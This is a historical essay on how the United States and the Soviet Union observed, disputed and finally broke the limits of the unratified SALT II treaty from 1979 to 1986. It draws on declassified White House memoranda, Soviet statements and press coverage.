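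The retirement of the submarine Sam Rayburn is the best evidence that observing SALT II changed American forces before 1986. The earlier retirements had removed weapons that were obsolete or already out of use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Navy meant to keep its Poseidon boats until they reached thirty years of service, between 1993 and 1998, so the Sam Rayburn went about eight years early. That may overstate the loss, since Reagan said in 1986 that the Navy had long planned to retire two of the oldest Poseidons as soon as their reactor cores ran out. Reagan also denied that he had been observing SALT II, saying he had dismantled the boat to give the Soviet Union more time, "not to comply with or abide by a flawed and unratified treaty". Whatever his reason, the submarine's tubes were filled with concrete and the American count was 1,198.

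### What the Soviet Union dismantled

Soviet officials said that observing SALT II had required them to give up more. According to official Soviet figures from 1986, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow unsurprised by US shift on SALT II*, the Soviet Union had dismantled 93 strategic weapons to stay within the treaty's limits and the United States had dismantled 16. The American 16 were presumably the missile tubes on the submarine Sam Rayburn. The figures seem to leave out weapons that either side had retired under SALT I. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that under that agreement Moscow had dismantled more than 200 old land-based missiles since 1974 and, more recently, ten submarines carrying 160 missiles.

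Those numbers are some evidence of Soviet willingness to destroy launchers on schedule, but they are a poor measure of restraint, because a side with many old weapons and a busy production line will have more to destroy. Between 1979 and 1984, while the Soviet Union was dismantling launchers, the number of warheads on its ballistic missiles rose from about 6,800 to 9,200.

The count of MIRVed land-based missiles is more revealing. The Soviet Union had 608 launchers for them when it signed the treaty and almost 700 by 1980. In 1983 it put 30 more SS-19s into silos that had held older SS-11s, which brought the total to 818, two short of the ceiling of 820. Then the conversions stopped, though 520 SS-11s remained in their silos. The Federation's staff attributed the halt to SALT II. Soviet planners had helped to negotiate the ceiling and may never have wanted many more than 820, but they went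 on to develop another MIRVed land-based missile, the SS-24, and under the ceiling they would have to retire fairly modern missiles to deploy it.

The best confirmation that the Soviets kept to the MIRV ceilings comes from Poindexter, who told Reagan in his secret memorandum that they had continued to dismantle MIRVed systems to make room for new ones "in accordance with SALT procedures". The memorandum was about how to respond to Soviet misconduct, so he had every reason to report a breach of those ceilings if he knew of one. Reagan's directive of June 1985 lists many Soviet offences, but exceeding the 820, 1,200 or 1,320 ceilings is not among them.

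The Soviet Union could stay within the numerical limits and still disappoint the United States. It removed the missile launchers from a retired submarine to comply with SALT I, then rebuilt the submarine, making it longer, to carry long-range cruise missiles. In his directive, Reagan conceded that this broke no rule but said the rebuilt submarine was about as threatening as the original.

### Which total applied?

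The Soviet Union declared 2,504 delivery vehicles in 1979 and still had about 2,500 in 1985. It never came down to the treaty's initial ceiling of 2,400 or the later one of 2,250.

Conservative critics counted this as cheating. In *SALT II*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, Hamm and Green (1985) put the Soviet force at over 2,500 launchers against about 1,900 American ones, and said Moscow should have cut to 2,250 by 1 January 1981. Article XI required the reductions to begin by that date and finish by 31 December 1981. The complaint still holds with the later deadline, since Holmes (1985), in *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, also for Heritage, wrote in December 1985 that the Soviet force was at least 250 over the limit.

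Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the Soviet defence minister, gave the other reading in a *Pravda* article of 6 November 1985, translated in the CIA's *Osolapov Rejects Reagan Offer to Share SDI* (1985). He wrote that the limit of 2,400 applied when the treaty came into force, "that is, after its ratification", with 2,250 to follow by the end of 1981. Real reductions, he argued, would have begun if the United States had ratified. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to make cuts but not, on balance, the United States, so Sokolov could easily blame the Senate for the fact that they had not happened.

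The treaty's wording gives some support to both positions. Article III sets the 2,400 ceiling "upon entry into force", and Article XI counts the time allowed for destroying any excess from the same day, with four months for land-based launchers, six for submarine launchers and three for bombers. Because the treaty never entered into force, those periods never began. The 2,250 ceiling, however, has calendar dates. A government that had promised to keep to SALT II, as Brezhnev did in 1980, might fairly be expected to meet a date written into it. But the cut to 2,250 was plainly a step down from 2,400, and it would be strange to owe the second cut without the first. Since 1982 the United States had also promised only not to undercut the agreements, and Moscow did not undercut SALT II by keeping launchers it already had.

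The Federation of American Scientists took roughly this view in 1984. Its study contrasted the Soviet total, which was already above the limit at signature and stayed there, with a deliberate decision to exceed a MIRV ceiling after being below it. A signatory's customary duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose supports the same view.

Other Americans measured Soviet conduct against 2,504, the number of launchers the Soviet Union had on 18 June 1979. No article of the treaty mentions this figure, but it came to serve as a ceiling because a promise not to make things worse needs a starting point. Senator Steve Symms, in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, warned Reagan on the eve of the Geneva summit of November 1985 that new Soviet missiles might already have taken the total past 2,504. Gertz (1986) reported an American count of between 2,522 and 2,544, and mistakenly called 2,504 the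 SALT II limit on warheads. If the estimate was right, the excess of 18 to 40 launchers could also have come from a delay in dismantling old missiles as new ones arrived, like the 41 late launchers of 1976.

The administration did not settle on a number either. Reagan's June 1985 directive listed the Soviet total among unresolved "serious concerns", a milder finding than a violation. In 1986 Poindexter wrote that Moscow had exceeded the limit on delivery vehicles, but he did not say whether he meant 2,250, 2,400 or 2,504. The Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* (1986) discussed a future in which the Soviet Union kept more than 2,500 launchers and bombers and still stayed within the treaty's sublimits, as if the total were a separate matter.

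A government can observe a ban on new silos, or on an 821st launcher, whenever it chooses, but a duty to destroy something needs a deadline, and the negotiators had tied most of SALT II's deadlines to its entry into force. The Soviet Union was to destroy twelve launchers for orbital missiles at its Tyura-Tam test range within eight months of that date. Within six months it was to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that satellites could see they were not bombers. A protocol barring mobile land-based missiles was to start on the same day and end on 31 December 1981, so it would have expired before Reagan's pledge even if the Senate had approved everything. An informal promise to observe "SALT II" left open which of these provisions applied and from when, and neither government ever published a list of the clauses it meant.

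### The SS-25

The most serious US charge on weapons concerned the SS-25, a single-warhead missile on a mobile launcher. SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light land-based missile. The Soviet Union had named the SS-24 as its new type, and it called the SS-25 a permitted modernization of the SS-13, which it had first tested in the 1960s.

The treaty counted a missile as a new type if it had a different number of stages or type of fuel from an existing one, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. Throw-weight is the weight of what the missile delivers: its warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. The American government held that the SS-25 far exceeded the permitted differences and was therefore a new type. According to the report that Gertz described, intelligence from more than 20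 flight tests showed that it was a completely different missile, with 50 per cent more throw-weight than the SS-13.

If the American figure for the SS-25 was right, Moscow's description could be true only if the SS-13's throw-weight was at least 43 per cent higher than the Americans believed (1.5 divided by 1.05 is about 1.43). An error that large was conceivable for a missile first tested in the mid-1960s, and the result could depend heavily on which aiming devices were counted in the old missile's throw-weight. The Federation of American Scientists' study concluded that the available data did not permit a clear answer.

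Moscow's defence that the SS-25 was a version of the SS-13 raised another problem, because it placed the missile among the types tested before May 1979. If a missile of such a type carried one warhead and a device for aiming it, SALT II required the warhead to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. This rule was meant to stop a government from testing a missile with one light warhead and adding more later. American officials put the SS-25's warhead at 40 to 50 per cent of throw-weight, so on their figures the missile broke SALT II whichever way Moscow classified it. The Federation's staff thought this measurement uncertain as well, and pointed out that even at 40 per cent there would be room for at most one extra warhead.

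The 1984 study was written in October, when the administration itself still called the SS-25 only a probable violation. By June 1985 Reagan's directive had dropped the word "probable," and later that year the Soviet Union deployed the missile. The American case looks stronger than the study allowed, though almost all the public evidence for it came from the U.S. government.

The study and the directive did agree on why the SS-25 mattered more than the surplus launchers. The Federation's staff argued that customary law, strictly read, barred a signatory only from irreversible acts, which in practice meant testing new missiles. A government can scrap an extra launcher, but it keeps what it learned from a flight test. Reagan's directive also called the SS-25 an irreversible violation and reserved the right to respond.

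The intended response was Midgetman, a small American missile with a single warhead. The United States had already used its one new type on the MX, so Midgetman would have broken the same clause, as both the Federation's staff and Hamm and Green acknowledged. The Scowcroft Commission, a bipartisan panel that advised Reagan on missiles, had recommended moving to small single-warhead missiles because they were less vulnerable and less threatening. By the mid-1980s, both countries had military reasons to want a second new missile. They could have amended the clause if the treaty had been in force, but the informal arrangement had no procedure for doing so, and Moscow had in effect gone ahead with its second missile under a disputed label.

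### Test data in code

During a flight test, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. American listening posts picked up these signals, which helped analysts work out characteristics such as throw-weight.

Soviet encryption of missile telemetry had come up in the 1979 debate. An understanding attached to Article XV of SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty. Reagan's directive called the Soviet practice a violation. A later one, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (early 1987, Office of the Historian), said that Moscow had encrypted almost all of its missile telemetry and that this had hindered American verification of key provisions.

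The Federation's staff examined three SALT II charges in 1984 and took only the one about encryption seriously. They also saw why the commission could not resolve it. To show that a particular coded signal impeded verification, American officials would have had to say which measurements they needed, which would have revealed what they could and could not intercept. The negotiators had never written down which data verification required, so Moscow could encrypt nearly everything and maintain that it was within its rights. Ratification alone would not have fixed this defect in the clause.

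The Soviet answers on SALT II were mostly general. In his directive, Reagan complained that the United States had raised its concerns for years, in the commission and elsewhere, without getting a satisfactory explanation or a correction. Soviet officials told the *Monitor* that they had kept to the treaty scrupulously. After Reagan announced his decision in June 1985, a Soviet government statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, accused the United States of "crawling" out of SALT II instead of renouncing it.

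Some of the lesser charges show that the accusers were unsure what the rules were. Hamm and Green, writing for Heritage, said that Moscow had deployed the SS-16, an older mobile missile, in breach of the SALT II protocol, which would have expired in 1981. The ban was actually in an understanding attached to the treaty itself, and was to last the treaty's full term. Reagan's directive called the deployment a probable violation, while the Federation's study found little basis for concern. Hamm and Green also accused Moscow of building more than 30 Backfire bombers a year, but that limit was not in the treaty. Brezhnev had given Carter a written statement about the aircraft two days before they signed and had confirmed the figure of 30, and Carter had replied that he considered the commitments essential to SALT II. It was unclear whether a promise to observe the treaty also covered an assurance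 given alongside it.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the same years the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty, which both countries had ratified. It was building a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, that could track many objects at once. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outward, because one deep inside could help guide a nationwide missile defence. Directive 260 found that the radar's location, orientation and capability all violated the treaty.

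Sokolov denied it in his *Pravda* article. He wrote that the radar would only track objects in space, which the ABM Treaty permitted, and would not be used for missile defence or early warning. He then accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own large radars in Greenland and Britain.

The comparison counts against the simple view that states keep arms limits because they are legally binding. Moscow built a radar that a binding treaty prohibited, yet stopped two launchers short of a ceiling that was not legally binding. It was not counting on secrecy, since satellites can find a radar that size at least as easily as a silo. One radar and one set of ceilings cannot establish much more, and Moscow may simply have wanted a radar in that spot more than an 821st launcher.

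Ratification did help in the argument that followed. Neither government doubted that the ABM Treaty's articles applied, so they disagreed only about what the radar was for, and construction would eventually provide evidence on that. They never got as far as disputing the facts about SALT II's total of delivery vehicles, because they had not agreed on the number. American reports on Soviet conduct distinguished between the two kinds of commitment, accusing Moscow of violating a "legal obligation" in some cases and a "political commitment" in others. Washington could also keep demanding a specific remedy for the radar. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed American delegates to the ABM Treaty's third five-year review to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle it. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had violated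 the treaty.

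## The American decision to stop, 1985–1986

By early 1985 Reagan had twice reported to Congress that Moscow was violating arms agreements. This gave him grounds to drop his conditional pledge of 1982, but he waited until May 1986 to announce that he would stop observing SALT II, and until November to exceed one of its ceilings. Each time he reviewed the policy, a new American weapon was about to put the United States over a limit.

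### Five options in June 1985

The review of 3 June 1985 came a few months before the Trident submarine Alaska was due at sea. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record a discussion of five options, and the Reagan Library's *Arms Control* folder holds the drafts describing them.

| Option | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| A | Keep observing SALT I and SALT II, and rely on the existing weapons programme |
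| B | Keep observing them, and ask Congress for extra money to answer Soviet violations |
| C | Observe them with exceptions, such as laying up Poseidon submarines without destroying them |
| D | Stop observing them |
| E | Replace them with "independent restraint", which Washington would define alone |

Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to keep the ceilings. He said limits worked to the American advantage because Moscow had open production lines and a mobile missile. He favoured option B, but if Congress would not provide the money, he would accept option C and lay up the submarine Sam Rayburn so that the Navy could return it to service later.

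Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, replied that the Soviet Union could add 7,000 warheads without exceeding any SALT limit, while the limits kept the United States from fielding Midgetman or putting more MIRVed missiles in its silos. He proposed combining options D and E. The United States would not announce a break immediately, but after SALT II's term ended in December 1985 it would no longer consider itself bound by the limits and would set its own restraint. He thought option C was the worst choice because the United States would admit to exceptions and the Soviet Union would not.

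William Casey, the director of the CIA, and Edwin Meese, the attorney general, also leaned towards E. Casey expected Moscow to have up to 12,000 warheads by 1990 whatever Washington did. Meese said that since the agreements had no legal force, the issue was how to get into "the best propaganda position". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said he favoured D emotionally but C on common sense. He called the request for extra money phony, because the administration had catalogued the violations two years earlier without asking Congress for any. Paul Nitze, a senior arms adviser, thought the only real decision concerned one submarine and the rest was a matter of wording.

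The military evidence supported Nitze. It came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had every reason to say so if the ceilings were hurting American forces. Their chairman, General John Vessey, told the meeting that keeping or retiring the older missiles would make little difference to the outcome of a war if the United States deployed all 100 of its planned MX missiles. The Chiefs had already told Weinberger that they could accept either continued observance or independent restraint. Kelley estimated in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Kelley)* that continued observance would have little effect on the modernization programme for two or three years.

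Reagan asked how to answer the charge that the Soviet Union had dismantled 755 systems and the United States 294. Vessey said the United States had fitted MIRVs first, so Moscow was now dismantling much older single-warhead weapons to make room for its own MIRVs. Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answer yet.

The next day Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, pressed for B. In *Memorandum From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, he argued that the Soviet Union could exceed the limits far more easily than the United States, and that it would do so to make a political point, even without any military need, if it could blame Washington. He also defended the agreed procedure for destroying submarines because satellites could easily check it, and he did not believe that Moscow would send people to look down the empty tubes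 of a submarine in storage. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote "I agree" on the memorandum.

### Three tests for Moscow

Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 173, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, on 10 June 1985. He kept the no-undercut policy, which meant the Navy had to give up the submarine Sam Rayburn. At each later milestone he would decide case by case, depending on whether Moscow had corrected its violations, reversed or substantially reduced its military build-up, and negotiated seriously on reductions in Geneva. The Pentagon was to report on possible American responses by 15 November.

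Only the test about violations concerned conduct that SALT II forbade. The treaty permitted much of the Soviet build-up, so the Soviet Union could have complied with every article and still failed. The test about Geneva depended on how Washington judged Soviet bargaining, which Reagan was already calling intransigent. The Soviet Union could not fully meet even the test about violations, since Reagan held that the SS-25 breach was irreversible.

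Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, objected at once. According to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, he took the message to mean that Moscow must end violations it denied committing and talk only about reductions, ignoring space weapons, or face a list of problems from Weinberger in November. "You are putting us on probation and setting yourself up as the Judge," he said.

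Washington had reserved the right to judge Soviet conduct since 1982, and Moscow was equally free to judge American conduct. Dobrynin had a stronger complaint about the standards, because no text defined how large a Soviet build-up was too large or what counted as serious negotiation.

### The eighth Trident

SALT II's term ran out on 31 December 1985, and Reagan did not change US policy. The question of whether to keep observing the treaty's limits returned because the eighth Trident submarine, the Nevada, was due to begin sea trials in May 1986. After retiring the Sam Rayburn, the United States had 1,198 launchers for MIRVed missiles, and the Nevada's 24 tubes would bring the number to 1,222. Retiring one Poseidon submarine would leave 1,206, so the United States would have to retire two to stay under the ceiling of 1,200.

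On 25 March Reagan's advisers went through eight possible responses to Soviet violations, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Weinberger favoured two that would break SALT II's numerical limits. The Navy would preserve two old Poseidon submarines, and the Air Force would move 50 MIRVed Minuteman III missiles from storage into silos that held single-warhead missiles, for a net gain of 100 warheads. Most of the other six, such as a faster programme for an advanced cruise missile, would not have broken a ceiling.

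John Whitehead, standing in for Shultz, said there was no benefit in sending two old submarines back to sea, and that 100 warheads added little to a stock of about 7,000. He said it would cause trouble with Congress, distress the allies and give Moscow an opening to ignore every limit. The Soviet Union had shown restraint on its numerical levels, he said, and the limits were useful, though feeble. Adelman answered that the Soviet force was already over its total by about two Poseidons' worth of launchers, or 32, which suggests he was counting from 2,504, the Soviet total at signature. He also worried that the longer the administration abided by SALT II, "the more it becomes the Reagan treaty".

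Admiral William Crowe, Vessey's successor, thought the Minuteman proposal offered the greatest military benefit but called the decision a political judgement. James Baker, the treasury secretary, said most of the options were symbolic and asked why the government needed symbolism now. Poindexter replied that the next Trident submarine was going to sea in May.

Before a second meeting on 16 April, the council's staff summarized the outside pressure. *Memorandum From William Wright, Robert Linhard, and Sven Kraemer* reported that 53 senators had written to ask Reagan to keep observing both agreements through 1986, and that 34 wanted a response to Soviet violations. Some of the 34 asked him to keep the two submarines. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had written to call the existing policy "an important act of statesmanship" and advise continued restraint. The allies generally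 accepted that Washington had to respond somehow, but were watching for signs that it was losing interest in arms control.

The agencies remained divided. The State Department wanted to retire both submarines. The Pentagon wanted to remove their fuel and keep them for a year, at about $23 million each, while it decided their future. Adelman and his ally Edward Rowny, another arms adviser, proposed dismantling one Poseidon and five old Titan missiles, which would satisfy SALT I but leave the United States six launchers over SALT II's ceiling. Casey's notes, in the CIA's *DCI Talking Points* (1986), proposed a looser formula, under which the United States would declare itself free to take any step its security required while Soviet violations lasted, without "tearing up the Treaty".

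Poindexter proposed a compromise between Shultz and Weinberger. Crowe had said that the ceilings had only a marginal effect on American or Soviet military capability. On that basis, Poindexter advised Reagan that breaking them without a strong military reason would make it much harder to win help from Congress and the allies. He recommended that the Navy dismantle the two submarines, as Shultz wished, and that Reagan announce he would exceed a ceiling in November unless Moscow met his terms, as Weinberger wished. Poindexter admitted that this would "kick the can down the road", but he thought a break would be easier to defend in November, when the Navy would have no other submarine near the end of its planned life that it could dismantle to offset new bombers.

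Reagan approved the plan as a basis for consultation, and on 21 April signed a directive setting out his tentative judgments, *Consultations on U.S. Interim Restraint Policy* (White House, 1986). The press got the story before Nitze and Rowny could brief the allies. In a statement that day, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House said that it would make no final decision until the consultations were complete. Vice President Bush's aides Gregg and Watson were less guarded. Their *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)* told Bush, in a paragraph he underlined, that the Soviet Union could hardly return to observing the agreements in time, which made the November breach "a foregone conclusion".

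The consultations seem to have changed little. The policy Reagan announced on 27 May followed Poindexter's timetable, but in firmer language. From then on, he said, the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". The Nevada began its trials the next day.

Reagan ordered the two Poseidons dismantled but would not describe this as observing SALT II. In his statement, held by the Reagan Library, he said he would have kept them if refuelling had offered enough military value for the money. An overhaul cost about $167 million a boat. He conceded only that the United States would remain "technically in observance" of the treaty until it equipped its 131st bomber with cruise missiles. Dismantling the boats had the same effect on the ceiling as it would have had if he had done it out of respect for the treaty, but because he had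 justified it by cost, Moscow, Congress and the allies could not treat it as a promise of further retirements.

### Reagan's four reasons

Reagan gave four reasons for abandoning the ceilings. He said that Moscow had violated SALT II, that the United States had never ratified it, that it would have expired in 1985 even if ratified, and that its limits were badly designed.

The Soviet violations were the most relevant reason for stopping, because the American pledge had always depended on Soviet restraint. The evidence on the SS-25 and on coded test data was fairly strong, and even Whitehead did not defend Soviet conduct as a whole. But Moscow had kept to the three MIRV ceilings, and Reagan chose to exceed one of them. Adelman compared SALT II to the tax code, in which nobody may choose which provisions to obey. The analogy supports making some response, but it does not explain why the response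 should be more cruise-missile bombers, which would neither offset a mobile missile nor make Soviet test data readable. The obvious answer to the SS-25 was Midgetman, which was not ready. The choice of bombers was consistent with Reagan's June 1985 directive, in which he told officials that a response need not match the violation in kind, but it gave Moscow little reason to correct any particular violation.

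Reagan was right that the agreements lacked legal force. *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*, addressed to Poindexter, says that in 1977 Washington and Moscow deliberately used different wording in their statements on SALT I so that nobody could mistake them for a binding agreement. It adds that Washington told Moscow in 1981 that it did not intend to ratify SALT II, and that this ended any duty under customary law. If that message was as clear as the memorandum suggests, the Navy secretary's 1981 claim that SALT II did not legally bind the United States was sounder than it looked at the time. The memorandum also mentions a lawsuit, under the name Hollings, that rested on section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act and had "bothered the President". Still, the agreements had no more legal force when Reagan made his pledge in 1982, so this reason shows that he was free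 to stop but not why he should.

Linhard and Kraemer raised the option of dropping SALT II but continuing to observe SALT I, which the public debate had mostly overlooked. Adelman wanted this, and the Joint Chiefs would probably have preferred it. It would have kept some constraint on Soviet missiles, including the heaviest ones, but it would also have prolonged the unequal totals set in 1972. Reagan agreed to drop both agreements.

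The expiry date is a weaker argument for stopping. SALT I had expired nearly five years before Reagan promised not to undercut it, and SALT II's expiry date passed in December 1985 without any change in policy. A planner deciding on forces for the 1990s could fairly object to limits that the negotiators had meant to last until 1985, but that is a reason to set new limits, and Washington had none that Moscow accepted.

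Reagan complained, correctly, that SALT II had left both sides room to add MIRVed missiles. By his own account, however, Soviet forces were now within a few launchers of the ceilings of 820 and 1,200, so limits that had permitted growth for seven years were about to begin restricting it. He also objected that the number of Soviet warheads had kept growing, but by dropping SALT II he gave up its cap on how many warheads each type of missile could carry.

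Except for the expiry date, all of this had been true in June 1985, when Reagan retired the submarine Sam Rayburn. By May 1986, what the United States had to give up to stay within the ceilings was about to change. Poindexter had told Reagan that the country had so far met them by dismantling "rather aged systems", and that after May this might no longer be possible.

### A pledge tied to Soviet numbers

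In place of the ceilings, Reagan promised that the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or strategic ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. In public, he made both promises on the condition that the threat did not change significantly. The classified *National Security Decision Directive 227* omitted this condition. In the directive, he also told the Pentagon to preserve the option of encrypting American missile tests, a practice for which he was condemning the Soviet Union, and to say nothing about this in public.

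The promises did little to constrain the United States, which had hundreds fewer delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union and fewer warheads on its missiles. Neither promise limited the number of cruise missiles on bombers, which the United States was about to increase. Unlike SALT II's fixed total, a ceiling that moves with the other side's forces avoids an argument about whether the right figure is 2,250, 2,400 or 2,504, but it would also rise with every launcher the Soviets added.

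In July 1986 Soviet delegates to the Standing Consultative Commission rejected Reagan's call for a new framework of mutual restraint and said the American approach was unfair. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 236*, Reagan still ordered a study of replacement limits. He asked which numbers and counting rules to propose, and whether to put them in a treaty, an executive agreement or parallel political commitments.

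The interagency group that wrote the study strongly preferred a unilateral statement. The executive summary, attached by Kraemer and Linhard, in *Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard*, gives the reasons. A statement would not distract from the talks on a reductions treaty, would leave Washington freer to change its policy, and would make it harder to argue that Congress had to consent. The group rejected SALT II's central limits as obsolete and set out three broad choices:

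- Option A kept the two promises of May and nothing more.
- Option B added limits such as 450 American heavy bombers, and no more than 10 warheads on a land-based missile or 20 cruise missiles on a bomber if Moscow did the same. It also included exchanges of data and notice of missile launches.
- Option C offered a mutual cut, either to 5 per cent below current Soviet levels of delivery vehicles and warheads or by dismantling launchers that carried 500 warheads on each side.

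The Joint Chiefs certified every version as militarily sufficient, assuming, among other things, full American modernization and Soviet observance. Weinberger accepted their analysis "as far as it goes" but doubted that Congress would pay for the modernization. He attacked the 500-warhead cut as cosmetic, because either side could build back up, and asked for Option A.

The CIA's annex dealt with how to count weapons, a problem that had troubled the observance of SALT II from the start. Both governments already understood what counted as a delivery vehicle, so Washington could simply announce its standard. Warheads could be counted in more than one way. An analyst might count the most that a missile had released in tests, with or without simulated releases, and Moscow could not know how many it might deploy unless the Americans told it which method they used. The agency therefore thought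 that even the simple pledge of May needed some understanding about terms and counting rules, if only inside the American government. In late November the policy still consisted only of the two promises.

### The 131st bomber

The next ceiling limited the combined number of MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with cruise missiles to 1,320. In June 1985 Reagan expected the 121st such bomber to exceed it, assuming that missile launchers would reach their own ceiling of 1,200. Retiring two Poseidon submarines cut the number of launchers by 32, from 1,222 to 1,190, so the total reached 1,320 with 130 bombers.

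The Air Force was converting B-52s faster than the White House had expected, and the 131st might have been ready by early November. Poindexter wanted to wait until near the end of the year because an earlier break might give Moscow an excuse to avoid a summit, antagonize Congress before it finished the defence budget, and turn the matter into an election issue. He saw no significant military harm in waiting.

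By late November the administration had one more chance to stay under the ceiling. Two Poseidons, identical to those Reagan had retired in the spring, were due for overhauls at about $170 million each. As Poindexter told him, scrapping them instead would have saved around $300 million. It would also have removed another 32 launchers, making room for 32 more bombers, about half of those the Air Force still planned to convert. The council's staff had drafted a plan to retire the boats on grounds of cost, published by the State Department, with the message that there was "no SALT Treaty to comply with".

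Reagan's advisers met on 25 November, hours after he announced Poindexter's resignation over the Iran-Contra affair. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that nobody argued for staying within the limit. Weinberger said the Navy could not dismantle the submarines for a year. Alton Keel, the acting national security adviser, agreed the ceiling would be broken for a time but asked whether the saving might help with Congress or the allies. Shultz, who had defended the limits for 18 months, now said SALT was behind them. Crowe wanted to keep the submarines for at least six more years, though he called their contribution modest.

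Shultz said they would have to explain how these boats differed from the ones they had broken up in May. "That isn't easy to explain," Crowe replied. Weinberger had claimed that the boats were a different type of submarine, and the note-taker recorded that Weinberger was wrong.

The spring and autumn decisions are therefore hard to reconcile on military grounds. In May Reagan had judged that refuelling two Poseidons was not worth the money, and in November he accepted a similar bill for two more. The difference was political, as Weinberger pointed out, because retiring submarines now would look like a retreat from the May announcement. Reagan had staked his word on breaking the limits. That evening, in a diary entry quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote of the Soviets, "to h—l with them we roll out the plane."

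The allies affected the timing of the decision more than its substance. European governments wanted Washington to stay within SALT II's MIRV ceilings even if it disowned the treaty, and Canada's government faced trouble at home over American cruise-missile tests on its territory. David Abshire, the American ambassador to NATO, urged Reagan to deploy the bomber before the alliance's defence and foreign ministers met in December. Shultz agreed, saying he would rather defend a finished decision than have the allies attack one Reagan had not yet made.

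In a memorandum to Reagan in Poindexter's name, Keel's staff wrote that the moment the bomber became operational was "somewhat arbitrary", and they chose Friday 28 November. Weinberger offered a four-page statement for Reagan to issue. Keel preferred a few sentences from the Pentagon, so that the announcement would look like the result of the May decision rather than a new decision. After several more days of testing, the aircraft was to return to its base at Carswell in Texas.

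## What followed the break, 1986–1991

When the 131st cruise-missile bomber landed at its Texas base on 28 November 1986, it put the United States one over SALT II's ceiling of 1,320. By September 1990 the United States was about 90 over that ceiling and 22 over another. The Soviet Union, which had promised to keep to the limits for a while longer, had exactly 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles, the most that SALT II would have allowed. Neither side in the debate over the treaty had predicted this very well. Critics had said its ceilings would deprive the United States of large numbers of warheads, and supporters had warned that the Soviet Union would build far past them.

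### Moscow's reply

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called the deployment "a major mistake" as he finished a visit to India, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. On 5 December his government announced that it would refrain "for the time being" from exceeding the limits of SALT I and SALT II. Three days later Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a deputy foreign minister, and General Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff explained the decision to reporters in Moscow. A translation appears in the Joint Publications Research Service's *Worldwide Report Arms Control* (1987).

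A Polish journalist asked how long "for the time being" would last. Bessmertnykh said it depended mostly on American conduct. The United States could retire something to offset the extra bomber, but if it kept exceeding limits, the Soviet Union would have to respond. He claimed that Moscow already had full legal justification to consider itself free of its pledges. Washington had been making the same kind of conditional promise since 1977.

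Another reporter asked why Moscow was making such a fuss over one aircraft. Bessmertnykh conceded that there was nothing "particularly tragic" about it and that the strategic picture had not changed, but he worried that the United States would go on to exceed other ceilings.

Chervov added that when Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October, the Soviet side gave Reagan a table of both countries' weapons by type, including warheads. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union had more delivery vehicles, and said this was because SALT II's reductions had never taken effect. The table was a rough substitute for the updated totals the two sides would have exchanged under a ratified treaty.

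Moscow gave up little by showing restraint and gained politically at once. *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands deplored the American deployment on the day it happened. A Soviet breach would have relieved Washington of that criticism.

There is less public evidence after 1986 on whether Moscow observed the SALT limits, partly because the American government stopped reporting on it. Reagan's directive of early 1987, reproduced in the State Department's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, left SALT out of that year's findings because the United States had put both agreements "behind us". In October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987), senators who favoured the limits said there was no evidence that Moscow had exceeded the launcher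 ceilings. Their opponents replied with other charges, including that the Soviets had aimed a missile test at waters a few hundred miles from Hawaii.

START I, the reductions treaty that replaced the SALT approach, provided much better evidence because the two governments attached a memorandum listing their forces as of 1 September 1990. The Soviet list has 744 land-based missiles with MIRVs, below SALT II's ceiling of 820, and 456 on submarines. Together they total 1,200, exactly SALT II's ceiling for the two categories combined. Adding 99 bombers with cruise missiles gives 1,299, against a ceiling of 1,320. The two treaties' counting rules differ in places, and a list for one day cannot rule out an excess in 1988 or 1989. But the exact match at 1,200 suggests that Soviet planners were still paying attention to the limit.

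### Congress and the defence budget

Congress had six months' warning of the American break. In June 1986 Senator Joseph Biden sponsored a bill to keep Reagan within SALT II's main limits, arguing that over the next 18 months Moscow would have to dismantle ten launchers for every one the United States dismantled. The Los Angeles Times' *Nitze Warns Congress on SALT II Bill* reported that Paul Nitze told a House panel it would be "a serious mistake" for Congress to set negotiating policy by law.

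On 19 June the House voted 256 to 145 for a resolution that the president should keep to the "numerical sublimits" of the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union did (Voteview, 1986). It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president and has no legal force. It covered only the part of SALT II that Moscow was observing. It left out the ceiling on all delivery vehicles, which the Soviet Union was over, and the disputed clauses on new missiles and coded test data.

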